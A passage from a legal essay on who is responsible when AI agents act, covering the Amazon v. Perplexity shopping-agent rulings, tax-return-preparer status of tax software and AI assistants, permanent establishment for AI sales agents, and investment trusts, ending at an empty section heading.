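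On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the same trial court as Lin, found that Amazon would probably succeed and barred Perplexity's AI agents from its site. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company collected Facebook users' data with their consent after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that the company needed Facebook's permission as well as the users'. Chesney reasoned that Perplexity likewise had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that this treats the supplier like a friend whom the customer sends to the shop and who needs their own permission to enter.

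The Ninth Circuit suspended the order a week later and set it aside on 4 August. Its three judges noted that the court in *Power Ventures* had assumed the company accessed Facebook and had dealt almost entirely with permission. They considered access first. The Supreme Court has held that accessing a computer means entering it or a particular part of it. The judges found that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers directly, because only the browser exchanged data with them. They concluded that the user had entered with the Assistant's help, rather than Perplexity entering with the Assistant as its tool. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entry.

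They also reasoned that the Act is a criminal statute as well as a basis for civil claims, and that courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They added that if Perplexity had broken in, its users might have committed a crime by helping.

Since a tool can belong to either side, the choice between user and supplier rested on the path the data took. That reasoning is weaker for Amazon's claim under California's computer crime statute. Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the state's definition of access includes causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers arguably do this when they choose what the Assistant clicks. The judges answered that the state statute also concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

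The two companies also disagreed about whether Comet is like an ordinary browser. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop. Amazon replied that the Assistant does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had described it as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges did not decide who was right. Data takes the same route in both browsers, but the comparison fails for the choice of what to do, because Safari does not pick the product.

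### What the Ninth Circuit left undecided

The judges ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win, and only on "access" under the two computer crime statutes. They did not say whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. Wilson Sonsini lists trespass to chattels (interference with another's property), interference with Amazon's contracts, and the federal ban on circumventing technical protections as claims that Amazon might still try. The judges also did not decide whether Amazon had validly withdrawn permission, since without access by Perplexity the question did not arise. They left open whether, on different evidence, a supplier's control over an AI agent could count as access.

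The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon may still enforce its terms of service against its own customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post on the ruling, asks where that leaves Perplexity's users, who may now be the ones at legal risk. He also links the case to older disputes about who acts through an automated system. In *Cablevision*, a court held that subscribers, not the company, made the copies when they used its remote video recorder. In a 2007 case, however, Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied ticket brokers with purchasing software and, on Goldman's understanding, kept helping them run it. He expects courts to look closely at what suppliers do for their users and to find at some point that the supplier has become the actor, though courts have not said where that point is.

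On 18 August Amazon asked for a rehearing before eleven judges. Its best argument, as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports it, concerned a user who types only "order paper towels" and never chooses Amazon. Perplexity's software decides to go there, presents the stored login details and clicks through to the purchase. The Ninth Circuit turned Amazon down on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling therefore stands, and the case has gone back to the trial court. A refusal to rehear a case does not endorse every step of the earlier reasoning, and the August opinion described a user who directs the Assistant to find something on Amazon.com, so a user who never chose Amazon remains a harder case.

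### Can both decisions be right?

The Workday and Perplexity rulings can be reconciled, mainly because the statutes differ. If taking part in a decision makes the supplier the actor, Perplexity, whose servers chose between clicks, looks at least as exposed as Workday, whose software chose between applicants. But Title VII imposes duties on an employer's agents as well as the employer, so both can be liable for one rejection. The provision that Amazon invoked applies to whoever accesses a computer, and has no similar wording for those who act on another's behalf. Unlike Title VII, it is also part of a criminal statute, and doubts about the meaning of such statutes favour the defendant.

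Workday's software decides about other people, while a Comet user is only shopping for themselves. That explains only part of the difference between the cases, because Amazon is an outsider too, and it objected. Discrimination law protects applicants from the decision itself, so it matters who makes the decision. The anti-hacking law protects computers from intruders, and the customers whose accounts the Assistant used had a right to be there. Leaving the supplier out also has different consequences in the two cases. Lin feared that nobody would be liable for some kinds of discrimination, whereas Amazon can still suspend a customer's account.

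Control does not distinguish the cases. Employers can override Workday's rejections and a Comet user can stop Perplexity's Assistant, but in both cases the supplier determines how the software gets from the customer's request to a result. The Comet user may have closer control, since they can watch the Assistant work, but the Ninth Circuit did not base its decision on that.

Where the software ran matters more. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* allege that Workday carries out the "screening, scoring, and rejection" from California, and in June Lin described Workday as taking part in the decisions "through its algorithmic decision-making tools". On those allegations, Workday performs the act on its own systems and would probably also count as the actor under the Ninth Circuit's approach. Both courts treat the software as a tool, but Lin attributes its work to the supplier and the Ninth Circuit attributes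 it to the user. Both attributions are defensible on the facts before each court.

### Changing the facts

The tests give different answers when the software moves to the user's computers. Suppose Workday's program ran entirely on each employer's computers, and Workday still wrote the scoring rules and kept them secret. Little would change under Lin's test, since the employers would still have handed over the choice of whom to reject. Under a test based on which computer did the work, the act would be the employers'.

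Suppose the household assistant runs on the supplier's machines and orders detergent at 3 a.m. while the family is asleep. Wu notes that AI agents are moving in this direction and gives the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which works on its own virtual computer. The supplier's computer then contacts the shop directly, so the main fact in Perplexity's favour is missing. If a court found that the supplier had accessed the shop, *Power Ventures* would become relevant again, and a supplier that continued after the shop objected would need the shop's permission as well as the family's. The change of machine would matter more than the family's absence, because a program on the family's own laptop that placed the same order overnight would still be using the family's computer on the family's standing instruction.

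Wilson Sonsini advises suppliers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their products visit. A supplier can follow that advice without changing what its AI agent decides, and the shop receives the same order either way. This is a weakness in a test of responsibility that depends on whose computer contacts the website. The test's strength is that a judge can establish from technical records which computer contacted which, without assessing how much judgment the software used.

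Wu would replace the location test with a purpose test. If an AI agent is carrying out a task for the user, the law should presume that the supplier shares the user's right to enter, wherever the software runs. The presumption would fail if the supplier used the visit for its own ends, such as by collecting the shop's prices for a commercial database while buying the detergent. Wu bases this on the agency rule that delegated authority extends only as far as the purpose for which the principal gave it.

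Wu's rule would produce sensible results for most shopping, but agency law supports only half of it. A friend who shops for someone else has that person's authority but still enters the shop. Agency law can therefore explain why the supplier may use the customer's permission, but not why the supplier has not entered at all. The rule also requires courts to reject the idea in *Power Ventures* that a website can shut out a customer's helper. Wu's separate argument for rejecting it is that the customer's login remains valid, and that a ban on one kind of software restricts how the customer may enter, not whether they may.

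A commentary on the blog internetcases compares the ruling with two copyright cases. In *Netcom*, an internet company was not responsible for copies its system made automatically when users posted messages. In *Aereo*, the Supreme Court held a company responsible for transmitting television programmes even though subscribers pressed the button, which the commentary attributes to the service being designed to produce that result. The commentary places Perplexity closer to *Netcom*. That seems right for a general browser assistant that can visit any site, but a product built to buy from one particular shop that had forbidden it would be closer to *Aereo*.

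### The household assistant under both tests

Lin's test comes from employment law, so it could apply to a family's shopping only by analogy. If it did, the supplier would be the family's legal agent for the jobs the family had delegated, and the software would remain a tool. The Ninth Circuit's test applies directly whenever the assistant visits a shop's website, but the answer depends on where the assistant runs.

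| Setting | Delegated function: is the supplier the family's agent? | Access: who enters the shop's computers if the assistant runs in the family's browser? | Who enters if it runs on the supplier's computers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers or calculates on request | No, the family decides | Nobody, as it takes no action there | Nobody, as it takes no action there |
| 2. Recommends and waits for approval | Only if the family approves without really deciding | The family | Undecided |
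| 3. Acts alone inside fixed limits | Probably not, if it only applies the family's list and limits | The family | Undecided |
| 4. Receives a goal and chooses its own actions | Yes | Probably the family, though less clearly if it never named the shop | Undecided, with the strongest case for the supplier |

Under the delegated-function test, the answer depends on who chooses the goods, so it does not change steadily with autonomy. In setting 3 the assistant orders from a fixed list without asking anyone, yet it resembles the spreadsheet because the family made every choice in advance. In setting 2 the family approves each basket, but if it approves forty proposals a week without reading them, Chang's reasoning would make the supplier the family's agent. A click of approval is weak evidence that the family chose the goods.

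Neither the access test nor the definition of an electronic agent depends on whether the software has a fixed list or an open goal. If the assistant runs in the family's browser, the family enters the shop either way. The "order paper towels" example is the best argument for distinguishing the two, and a court that wanted to do so could use the point about the supplier's control that the Ninth Circuit left open.

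Setting 3 is also less simple for the tax return than for groceries. The family writes the shopping list, but the supplier writes the tax rules that the assistant applies to the family's wages and bank interest. The comparison with a spreadsheet that applies the customer's own criterion therefore no longer fits.

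## When does tax software become a tax return preparer?

American tax law regulates people who prepare tax returns for money, and since 1985 the IRS has applied those rules to companies that sell tax software. The test depends on who supplies the tax law used in a return. How freely the software acts makes almost no difference, so the seller of a 1980s form-filling program and the supplier of an AI agent that files returns by itself are classified the same way.

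### The definition and its exception

Under the Internal Revenue Code, a tax return preparer is any person who prepares a return for compensation, or who employs others to do so. Preparing a substantial portion of a return counts as preparing the return. Someone who only provides "typing, reproducing, or other mechanical assistance" is not a preparer.

Under the Treasury Department's *Tax return preparer* regulation, an adviser is a preparer if the advice makes completing the return "largely a mechanical or clerical matter", even if the adviser never sees the form. This would include an adviser who tells a client exactly what to write on every line, and the client copies it out. A typist who only copies figures is not a preparer, because the typist doesn't decide what to report.

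The regulation illustrates the exception with two firms that file employment tax returns for businesses. The first takes figures from the client's records, signs the return with the client's authorisation and files it. It is not a preparer, because it gives no tax advice and exercises no discretion or independent judgment over the client's tax positions. The second also advises the client on whether its workers are employees or independent contractors, so it is a preparer. Signing and filing a return therefore do not by themselves make a firm a preparer. In a related Treasury Department example, an office worker who types clients' details into tax software is not a preparer, even though the worker has to judge which data field to use, because the worker decides nothing about the client's tax.

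### A program with an outdated rule

The IRS applied the definition to software in Rev. Rul. 85-189. A revenue ruling sets out the agency's view of how the law applies to stated facts, and courts are free to disagree with it. In this one, a company called X sold a program for completing the 1983 individual tax return. A customer, A, used it without any help from X:

1. The program explained each entry, including what counts as income and who counts as a dependent.
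2. A typed in the figures.
3. The program worked out which deductions and credits A could claim, and how much.
4. The program printed a figure for every line of the return.

X had designed the program for people who did not know tax law, and nobody at X saw A's return.

X had not updated its program for a 1982 amendment, section 48(q) of the Code. At that time, the buyer of business equipment could claim a tax credit for part of the price and also deduct the price over several years. The amendment required the buyer to subtract half of the credit from the price before deducting it.

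The ruling gives no amounts, but suppose A bought equipment for $10,000 and claimed a credit of $1,000. A should have subtracted half of the credit from the price and calculated the deduction on $9,500. With a first-year deduction of 15%, the correct figure was $1,425. X's program used the full $10,000 and deducted $1,500, which was $75 too much. If A paid tax at 30%, the error saved A $22.50 that year. By the time A had deducted the whole price, the excess would have reached $500. These amounts are small, but a fixed program repeats its mistake for every customer in the same position, so 10,000 such customers would deduct $750,000 too much in the first year.

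The IRS decided that X had prepared A's return, even though nobody at X had reviewed it or entered a figure on it. The test was whether X had "given substantive tax instructions in the computer program". The IRS found that it had, because the program made "substantive determinations" about how section 48(q) applied to A's facts.

The program was wrong because X had not added the section 48(q) rule to it. The IRS still treated the program as having made a determination about section 48(q), apparently because it produced a figure that the section governed. A seller can therefore be responsible for a determination about a rule that it never wrote into its software.

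### The two companion rulings

The IRS published two similar rulings in 1985. In *Rev. Rul. 85-187*, a firm ran a computer service for accountants and lawyers. The accountant or lawyer filled in a worksheet, deciding how to categorise income and which deductions to allow. The firm's staff typed the answers into its computer, which produced the return, and the accountant or lawyer normally signed it. The computer made the same depreciation error. The IRS held that both the firm and the professional were preparers of the return. The firm's calculation was substantive even though a trained person had already made the harder judgments.

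The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 85-188* (1985) concerned a cooperative that lent money to farmers and sold them a record-keeping system. The system's output included a completed Schedule F, the form for farm income and expenses. Because its computer calculated depreciation, the cooperative was a preparer for members whose Schedule F was a substantial portion of their return, but not for other members. One employee helped farmers enter their records, and the IRS considered him a preparer only when he made "independent determinations", such as deciding which items were deductible.

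The employee became a preparer only if he exercised his own judgment, but the cooperative became one through a program that could not exercise judgment. The two results are consistent if the IRS was looking for the person who decided how the law applied. Whoever set up the program decided that for depreciation, and the employee sometimes decided it when classifying a farmer's expenses.

Being a preparer had different consequences in each ruling:

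| Duty or penalty | Program sold to a taxpayer (85-189) | Service for professionals (85-187) | Farm cooperative (85-188) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for negligently or wilfully understating tax | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Give the customer a copy and keep a list of customers | Excused | The professional's duty | The cooperative's duty |
| Sign the return | Excused | The professional's duty | No duty |
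| Keep records of the preparers it employs | Excused | The firm's duty | The cooperative's duty |
| Penalty for cashing a customer's refund cheque | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Criminal penalty for disclosing customers' information | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The IRS excused the program's seller from the paperwork because the seller "had no involvement with the actual preparation of the return". That reason is in tension with its conclusion that the seller was the return's preparer. In effect, the IRS held the seller responsible for the accuracy of the program's tax rules and for customers' data, but excused it from duties that assume contact with the customer.

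When deciding whether to penalise negligence, officials considered the kind of error, how often it occurred, how much money was involved and the preparer's office practice. If a seller's software missed a change in the law that affected many customers, the frequency of the errors would count against the seller, even if each one was small.

### What still applies

Congress amended the preparer penalties in 2007, and the IRS (2008) published new regulations the following year. The penalties now cover more than income tax returns. According to The Tax Adviser, an accounting magazine, the penalty for an understatement depends partly on the preparer's fee, and officials take good faith into account unless the preparer was wilful or reckless. The current regulation keeps the clerical-matter rule almost word for word from the Treasury Department's older *Income tax return preparer* regulation, and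 it also keeps the exception for mechanical assistance. It does not mention software, so the 1985 rulings remain the closest guidance on it.

The rulings probably still stand, although a software seller could argue that they are out of date. The current examples of mechanical assistance refer to "discretion or independent judgment", and a program that multiplies a price by 15% uses neither. But in the example where the firm is not a preparer, the firm also gives no tax advice, while X's program told customers what counted as income and which credits they could claim.

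Newer provisions in the regulation limit who counts as a preparer. They separate the signing preparer, the individual with primary responsibility for the return's overall accuracy, from all other preparers. For the others, a part of the return does not count as substantial if it involves either less than $10,000 or both less than $400,000 and less than 20% of the taxpayer's income. A company whose software calculated only A's $1,425 deduction would fall below these limits. X would not benefit from them, since its program produced the whole return.

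The regulation also generally excludes advice about events that have not yet happened. An adviser who explains in October how buying a machine would affect a client's tax does not become a preparer if the client then buys it. Advice in March on how to report last year's purchase can make the adviser a preparer.

Treasury took a simpler approach to customers' data. Section 7216 makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, for a preparer to knowingly or recklessly disclose or use tax return information without permission. Treasury's *Penalty for disclosure or use of tax return information* regulation defines preparers to include anyone in the business of developing software "used to prepare or file a tax return", whether or not they charge a fee. Its examples include a brokerage firm that gives its clients free tax software, and a bank where one employee collects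 customers' information, a second prepares the returns, a third types them and a fourth files them electronically. Only the second employee is a preparer under the general definition, but all four are preparers under section 7216.

The regulation names software developers, so officials do not have to decide whether a program's calculations are substantive. But *When Is Consent Enough?* (Taylor, 2023) finds it unclear when the supplier of an AI platform that processes an accountant's client data becomes a preparer under section 7216. The regulation excludes services that relate only incidentally to return preparation, and this exclusion may or may not cover general AI platforms.

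### When a professional uses AI

On 24 June 2026 the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility, which disciplines tax professionals, issued Alert 2026-19 on generative AI. The alert creates no new duties for the lawyers, accountants and others covered by Circular 230, the Treasury's rules of conduct for people who represent taxpayers before the IRS. Under the alert, practitioners remain responsible for mistakes in AI-generated work, according to Peck's *Can Your Tax Advisor Use AI?* (2026).

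According to Thomson Reuters' *IRS Circular 230 AI guidance explained* (2026), practitioners must check the facts, citations and calculations in every AI-generated document before it reaches a client or the IRS. They must also understand how the tool works and where it goes wrong. The alert recommends using AI to support professionals, who should make the final decisions. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* quotes the statement that technology is "not a substitute for professional judgment".

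The same office accepts that generative AI can make "discretionary decisions, devoid of any human interaction", as quoted in Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). The practitioner is still responsible when software exercises discretion, and has more to check. The alert warns that relying on a tool whose workings are opaque may be unreasonable.

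The alert does not cover when the company that supplied the AI is also responsible. A former IRS commissioner, writing in The Tax Adviser's *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation*, calls the division of responsibility between the signing preparer and the AI vendor "legally unclear". Under Rev. Rul. 85-187, both can be preparers of the same return, and each is liable to penalties for its own negligence, but the ruling does not determine which of them must compensate the client.

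The alert does not protect a family that uses the household assistant without an accountant. The assistant's supplier is probably not a practitioner either. The IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility explains in *Drawing the Line* (2026) that merely preparing returns, even for pay, is not practice before the IRS. It cites *Loving v. IRS* (2014), in which a federal appeals court said that "tax-return preparers are not agents" because they have no authority to bind the taxpayer. A firm can therefore be a tax return preparer without being the customer's legal agent.

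### Who gave the instruction if nobody wrote the rule?

X's programmers decided how its software treated the price of a machine. The supplier of an AI agent may never have written a depreciation rule, because the language model learned about depreciation from its training text. The supplier could therefore argue that it has not "given substantive tax instructions."

That argument is weak for products sold for tax work. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, tax preparation companies' AI assistants generally draw on the tax code, regulations, IRS guidance and the companies' own experience, and accountants and tax experts review the material. A company that selects and reviews the material has given instructions in any ordinary sense, even if it did not write the individual answers.

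The argument is stronger for a general model, but accepting it would reward suppliers for taking less care. A company that hired accountants to check its assistant would be a preparer, while a competitor that connected an unchecked model to the IRS's filing system would not. The reasoning of Rev. Rul. 85-189 also weighs against the argument, since the IRS attributed a determination about section 48(q) to a program that contained no rule on that section. The clerical-matter regulation covers a person who "furnishes" information and advice, and a supplier can furnish advice that none of its employees composed.

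Negligence would be harder to show for a language model's mistake than in X's case, where officials could point to a specific change in the law that the company had missed. Such a mistake may have no identifiable source of that kind, so officials would have to examine how the supplier tested the assistant, how often it made the mistake and whether the supplier corrected it. The old penalty factors, which included frequency and office practice, suit that inquiry fairly well.

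### Free and paid software

Someone is a tax return preparer only if they work for compensation. The regulation excludes anyone who prepares a return "with no explicit or implicit agreement for compensation", even if they receive a small gift or favour. The exclusion makes sense for a neighbour who helps with a form and gets a bottle of wine.

The household assistant's supplier is unlikely to avoid preparer status just because its monthly fee also covers shopping and prescriptions. The IRS treated the farm cooperative as a preparer even though it charged a standard fee whether or not a member wanted a Schedule F. The supplier of a free chatbot is not a preparer if it has no agreement with the user for payment, however detailed the tax advice. It is an open question whether showing advertisements or using the conversation as training data could count as implicit compensation.

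The requirement can therefore lead the law to treat two people differently when they receive the same wrong answer from the same model, one on a free account and one on a paid account. This difference may matter more as people switch from professionals to chatbots. Soled and Galler, in *Tax Advice and AI*, describe AI as a free or low-cost source of tax information and expect taxpayers to increasingly rely on it when deciding what to report.

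### The household assistant and the chatbot

| Case | Is the supplier a preparer under the general definition? | Is it a preparer under section 7216? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting 1: calculates one deduction | Usually not, because the amount is too small | Yes, if it offers the assistant for tax returns |
| Setting 2: drafts the return and files after approval | Yes | Yes |
| Setting 3: files alone if the only income is wages and bank interest | Probably, because it still applies the tax rules to the whole return | Yes |
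| Setting 4: selects deductions and filing choices, then files | Yes | Yes |
| Free general chatbot answers one tax question | No | Probably not, if the supplier does not offer it for tax work |
| Paid general chatbot fills in every line from the user's documents | Probably | Unclear |

The answer changes between settings 1 and 2 because the assistant goes from calculating one entry to producing a whole return. The family's approval in setting 2 does not stop the supplier from being a preparer, because X was a preparer even though A typed in all the figures, could read the printout and was free not to file it. Filing without approval in settings 3 and 4 does not change the answer either, since a firm that only signs and files a client's figures is not a preparer.

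### A threshold that every program passes

X's 1980s program applied a fixed formula and already gave more than mechanical help, so software that chooses its own approach falls in the same category under the test. Judge Lin's exception in *Mobley* for software that applies the customer's criteria by rote would not cover X's program, because its rules came from the seller.

The low threshold makes sense if the aim is to hold someone responsible for wrong returns. A customer who underpays is no better off if the cause is a missing line of code rather than a language model's mistake. A higher threshold based on discretion would have let X escape responsibility for an error that only X could have prevented.

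The difficulty is that if the supplier in setting 4 has only the obligations that the IRS left to X, it need not give the family a copy of the return or keep a list of the families it has filed for. X's customers at least typed in their own figures and saw the result before filing. This family has asked for the lowest tax the law allows, and the assistant may claim a doubtful deduction that a cautious accountant would have discussed with them first. The IRS has required developers of filing software to correct errors that lead it to reject a return, but a deduction that is $75 too high would not normally cause a rejection.

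The IRS could narrow this gap without changing the definition. It excused X because X had no involvement in preparing the return. An assistant that runs on the supplier's computers, reads the family's documents and files the return involves the supplier in preparing every return. That supplier looks more like the farm cooperative, which had to give its members copies of their returns and keep a list of those members.

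## When does a machine or a trust count as carrying on business for tax?

Tax law also has to determine whether there is a business to tax, and where. A country normally taxes a foreign company's trading profits only if the company has enough of a presence there. The United States taxes an investment trust as a business if anyone has the power to manage its holdings. In the European Union, the amount of human work in an online service can determine which country collects value added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption. Using an AI agent can therefore stop a country from taxing a foreign company's profits or turn a tax-free trust into a taxable business.

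### A foreign company's place of business

Countries use treaties to settle which of them taxes a company that trades across borders. The UK has more than 100, and most follow a model from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to *INTM264200*, a page in the manual of HMRC, the British tax authority. Under the OECD Model, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a *permanent establishment* there. The usual kind is a "fixed place of business", such as an office or a factory, through which the company carries on all or part of its business.

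Officials and courts use the OECD's Commentary to interpret the Model, and under the Commentary machinery can be a place of business. The UN (2023) takes the same position in the commentary on its own model treaty. A company that installs vending machines abroad can have a permanent establishment there if it runs them for its own account, even if its staff only set up and maintain them, but not if it merely leases them to a local operator.

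The OECD extended this reasoning to the internet. Under the OECD's 1999 draft, according to a summary by San José State University, automated equipment could be a permanent establishment without "on-site human intervention". The OECD's *The Application of the Permanent Establishment Definition* (2000) revised the draft, and the rules later entered the Commentary. HMRC's *INTM264700* explains them. A website consists of software and data, so it has no location and cannot be a place of business, but the server that stores it is a physical object in a particular place and can be one. The server counts only if the company has it at its "own disposal", which means owning or leasing it and also operating it. Paying a hosting firm for space on its server is normally not enough.

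The Model also exempts places that a company uses only for preparatory or auxiliary work. A server that displays a catalogue would probably be exempt, but one that accepts orders, takes payment and delivers a digital product would not, because selling is the company's main business.

The British tax authority disagrees about servers, taking the view that a server cannot by itself be the permanent establishment of a company selling through a website, whether the company owns or rents it (HMRC's *INTM266100*). In the latest update of the Model, OECD (2025) records that Chile and Greece do not accept all of the server passages, that Mexico and Portugal reserve the right not to follow them, and that Türkiye has reserved its position.

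The British view is now hard to reconcile with British law. For tax periods starting in 2026 or later, legislation requires courts to read the domestic definition consistently with the Commentary as far as possible. The Commentary contains both the rule that a server can qualify and the British observation that it cannot. HMRC describes such observations as explaining how a country will apply the text, without disagreeing with it, yet it writes on its page about servers that the UK "does not concur" with other members. The conflict may never reach a court, because the British view favours foreign companies and HMRC is unlikely to argue against its own manual.

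### The person who closes the deals

A company can also have a permanent establishment without a fixed place of business if someone in the country regularly makes its contracts. Article 5(5) of the OECD's *Articles of the Model Convention with respect to Taxes on Income* (2017) applies to "a person" who acts there on the company's behalf and "habitually concludes contracts". Since 2017 it has also applied to a person who habitually plays "the principal role" leading to contracts that the company routinely concludes without material changes. The addition covers local staff who persuade the customer and then send the paperwork abroad for signature.

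An independent agent who acts in the ordinary course of business, such as a broker with many clients, does not create a permanent establishment. Someone who works almost exclusively for closely related companies is not independent.

Countries apply different versions of this test. The United States, Germany and five other European countries have reserved the right to use the pre-2017 text, which focused on authority to conclude contracts in the company's name. India and Nigeria go further than the current text and consider that taking part in negotiations can be enough in certain circumstances. The UK adopted the "principal role" wording in its domestic law from 2026, according to the UK government's *Reform of transfer pricing, permanent establishment and Diverted Profits Tax* (2025). Indonesia issued a similar anti-avoidance rule in December 2025, which EY (2026) describes as covering Indonesia-based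 "personnel or representatives".

All of these versions require a human being or a company to do the work. The Model defines a person to include an individual, a company and any other body of persons, so it excludes software, as agency law does.

### An AI sales agent on a rented server

Suppose a company in country R sells design software to firms in country S. For years it employed Clara, who lived in S, negotiated with customers and signed the contracts. Her work gave the company a permanent establishment in S. If $400,000 of its annual profit was attributable to that establishment and S taxed it at 25%, S collected $100,000 a year.

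The company then replaces Clara with an AI agent that writes to prospective customers, answers their questions, offers discounts and closes the contracts. It runs on capacity that the company rents from a cloud provider with a data centre in S. A tax inspector in S would get nowhere:

1. The AI agent is software and, like a website, has no location of its own.
2. The data centre has a location, but the cloud provider owns and operates it, so it is not at the company's disposal.
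3. The AI agent habitually concludes contracts, but it is not a person.
4. The cloud provider is a person, but it has no authority to make the company's contracts and it serves many other customers. HMRC reports the same two reasons for internet service providers.

S therefore loses the $100,000, although its firms buy the same product on the same terms. The UN's model treaty adds a test for services that a company provides in a country for more than 183 days in a twelve-month period, but this would not help S either, because it covers only services provided "through employees or other personnel".

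The inspector would have a better case if the company bought the AI sales agent as a service from an outside vendor, because the vendor is a person. Judge Lin's reasoning in *Mobley*, an employment case, gives the inspector some support, since it holds that a software supplier can be an agent when customers delegate a function to it. The inspector would still have to show that the vendor acts in S, which is hard if its staff and servers are elsewhere. A vendor with many unrelated clients would probably be independent, which would also weaken the inspector's case. The arrangement most at risk is a subsidiary in S that runs the software only for its parent.

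The answer also changes if the company leases its own server in S and runs the AI agent there. Most OECD members could then find a permanent establishment, because the company makes its sales through equipment at its disposal. The outcome therefore depends on the terms of a computer lease, regardless of how much the software decides. The company can move the server to a third country without its customers noticing.

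Even where a server counts, the taxable profit may be small. The 1999 draft did not address how much income belonged to such equipment. The OECD's current method, which UK legislation now refers to specifically, assigns risks and many assets to the workplace of the people who make the important decisions about them, and no such people work at an unattended server.

### Proposals to change the threshold

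An older OECD report on electronic commerce listed two ways to remove the uncertainty about servers by exempting automated activity. One would exclude activities without human intervention from the definition of a permanent establishment, and the other would provide that a server alone can never be one. Either would have confirmed that the AI sales agent creates no taxable presence, but the server rules stayed in the Commentary.

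The OECD's 2025 update dealt with people who work from home. An employee's home can be the employer's place of business, though generally not if the employee spends less than half of their working time there. Much also depends on whether the employer has a commercial reason for having someone in that country. According to PwC's *OECD issues 2025 Model Tax Convention update*, the dependent-agent threshold and its commentary did not change. A salesperson working from home in S can therefore create a permanent establishment, while an AI agent doing the same job from a data centre in S usually cannot.

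Tax lawyers have begun to object. A May 2026 issue of Tax Notes International carried an article by Lucas de Lima Carvalho on agentic AI as a permanent establishment and a cover article by Lucas Gribinski on why Article 5 fails for autonomous AI. The most direct fix would be to extend the dependent-agent test to automated systems that habitually conclude contracts. Drafters would then have to decide where software acts. If they chose the server's location, companies could move the server. If they chose the customer's location, any foreign company with an automated online shop could become taxable wherever it had regular customers, which would go far beyond replacing Clara.

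Some countries already have broader clauses. Australia and Chile reserve the right to find a permanent establishment where a company operates substantial equipment, and New Zealand where it uses or leases such equipment for more than six months. These clauses might cover a company's own AI data centre, but probably not a small share of someone else's. In 2021 the UN added Article 12B to its model tax treaty, which lets the customer's country tax payments for automated digital services even without a permanent establishment. That could apply to a family's subscription to the household assistant, but not to ordinary goods that an AI sales agent sells.

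### A trust that nobody may manage

In an investment trust, a trustee holds a pool of assets and investors buy certificates that each represent a share of it. If the trust only protects and conserves the assets, American tax law ignores it and the holders report its income as their own. If the trust is a business, it may owe tax itself. According to Mondaq, a crypto fund that counts as a business pays 21% tax on its net income, and its distributions are then generally taxable to investors as dividends. On $100 of net income, the fund pays $21 and investors generally owe tax on the remaining $79 when it is distributed.

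Under the Treasury regulation, an investment trust loses its passive status if its agreement gives anyone the power "to vary the investment" of its holders. The leading case is the Second Circuit's *Commissioner of Int. Rev. v. North American B. Trust* (1941). A company called the depositor set up a trust in 1932 with 311 bonds of $1,000 each and a bank as trustee. Whenever new investors joined, the depositor bought another bond for the pool. It could choose any bond that met the agreement's standards. Old and new investors shared the whole pool.

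This mattered because the depositor could move existing investors' money into new bonds without selling anything. Suppose ten investors each own a tenth of a pool of ten railway bonds, so each has $1,000 in the railway. Ten more investors join, and the depositor uses their money to buy ten bonds of a power company at the same price. Each of the twenty now has $500 in the railway and $500 in the power company.

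Judge Learned Hand concluded that the depositor had a "power, though a limited power, to vary the existing investments", and that this made the trust a business. On the same day the court treated the Chase National Bank's trusts as passive. Each unit of those trusts had to contain sixteen shares in each of thirty named companies, so new money could only buy more of the same shares. The United States Board of Tax Appeals, in *Chase Nat'l Bank v. Commissioner* (1940), had described the trustee's functions as "ministerial" and the depositor's power as limited to ordering the sale of unsafe investments. Hand's vote decided both cases, because one of his two colleagues would have treated both arrangements as businesses and the other would have treated neither as one.

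The classification depends on the power granted, whether or not anyone uses it. In the tax year before the court, the North American trustee bought no bonds and sold none to protect the quality of the pool, but Hand still counted the power to remove undesirable bonds against the trust. The example is imperfect because the depositor added bonds with a face value of $1.6 million that year. Even so, Hand's reasoning concerned what the depositor could do as long as new money came in, and under the regulation the power only has to exist.

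A trustee can have some discretion without the trust counting as a business. In a 1975 ruling, the IRS accepted a trustee who had to invest spare cash between quarterly payments in short-term government debt and bank certificates and hold them until they matured, since the trustee could not profit from price movements. In 1990 it accepted a trustee who could consent to changes in the guarantees behind the trust's bonds, if the trustee reasonably believed that this would preserve the bonds' credit rating. That decision requires judgment, but only about preserving what the trust already has.

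### The safe harbour for staking

The question came up again with crypto funds that stake their assets. On some blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers, owners can stake their units by locking them up to support the computers that check transactions, and they earn new units as a reward. According to Mondaq, tax advisers were unsure whether a fund would have a power to vary if it could change staking providers to save fees, set the parameters of a provider's software or alter the share of assets it staked.

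The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-31* (2025) created a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which staking does not endanger a trust's passive status. The trust may own only cash and a single type of digital asset. It must not seek "to take advantage of variations in the market", including changes in the size of staking rewards. The only directions it may give the staking provider are to stake or unstake. It must distribute the rewards, after expenses, at least quarterly.

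The strictest condition is that the trust must make all its units available for staking at all times, apart from a reserve for paying investors who leave and a few listed events such as a security flaw in the network. A trustee therefore cannot stake when rewards are high and stop when they are low. The trustee may use "reasonable judgment" about the reserve, but must base the underlying policy only on the stock exchange's requirement that investors can get their money out. As in the 1990 ruling, the trustee may exercise judgment to meet an obligation or protect the assets, but not to earn more. The IRS added that nobody should draw conclusions about trusts outside the safe harbour.

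### A trust rebalanced by an AI

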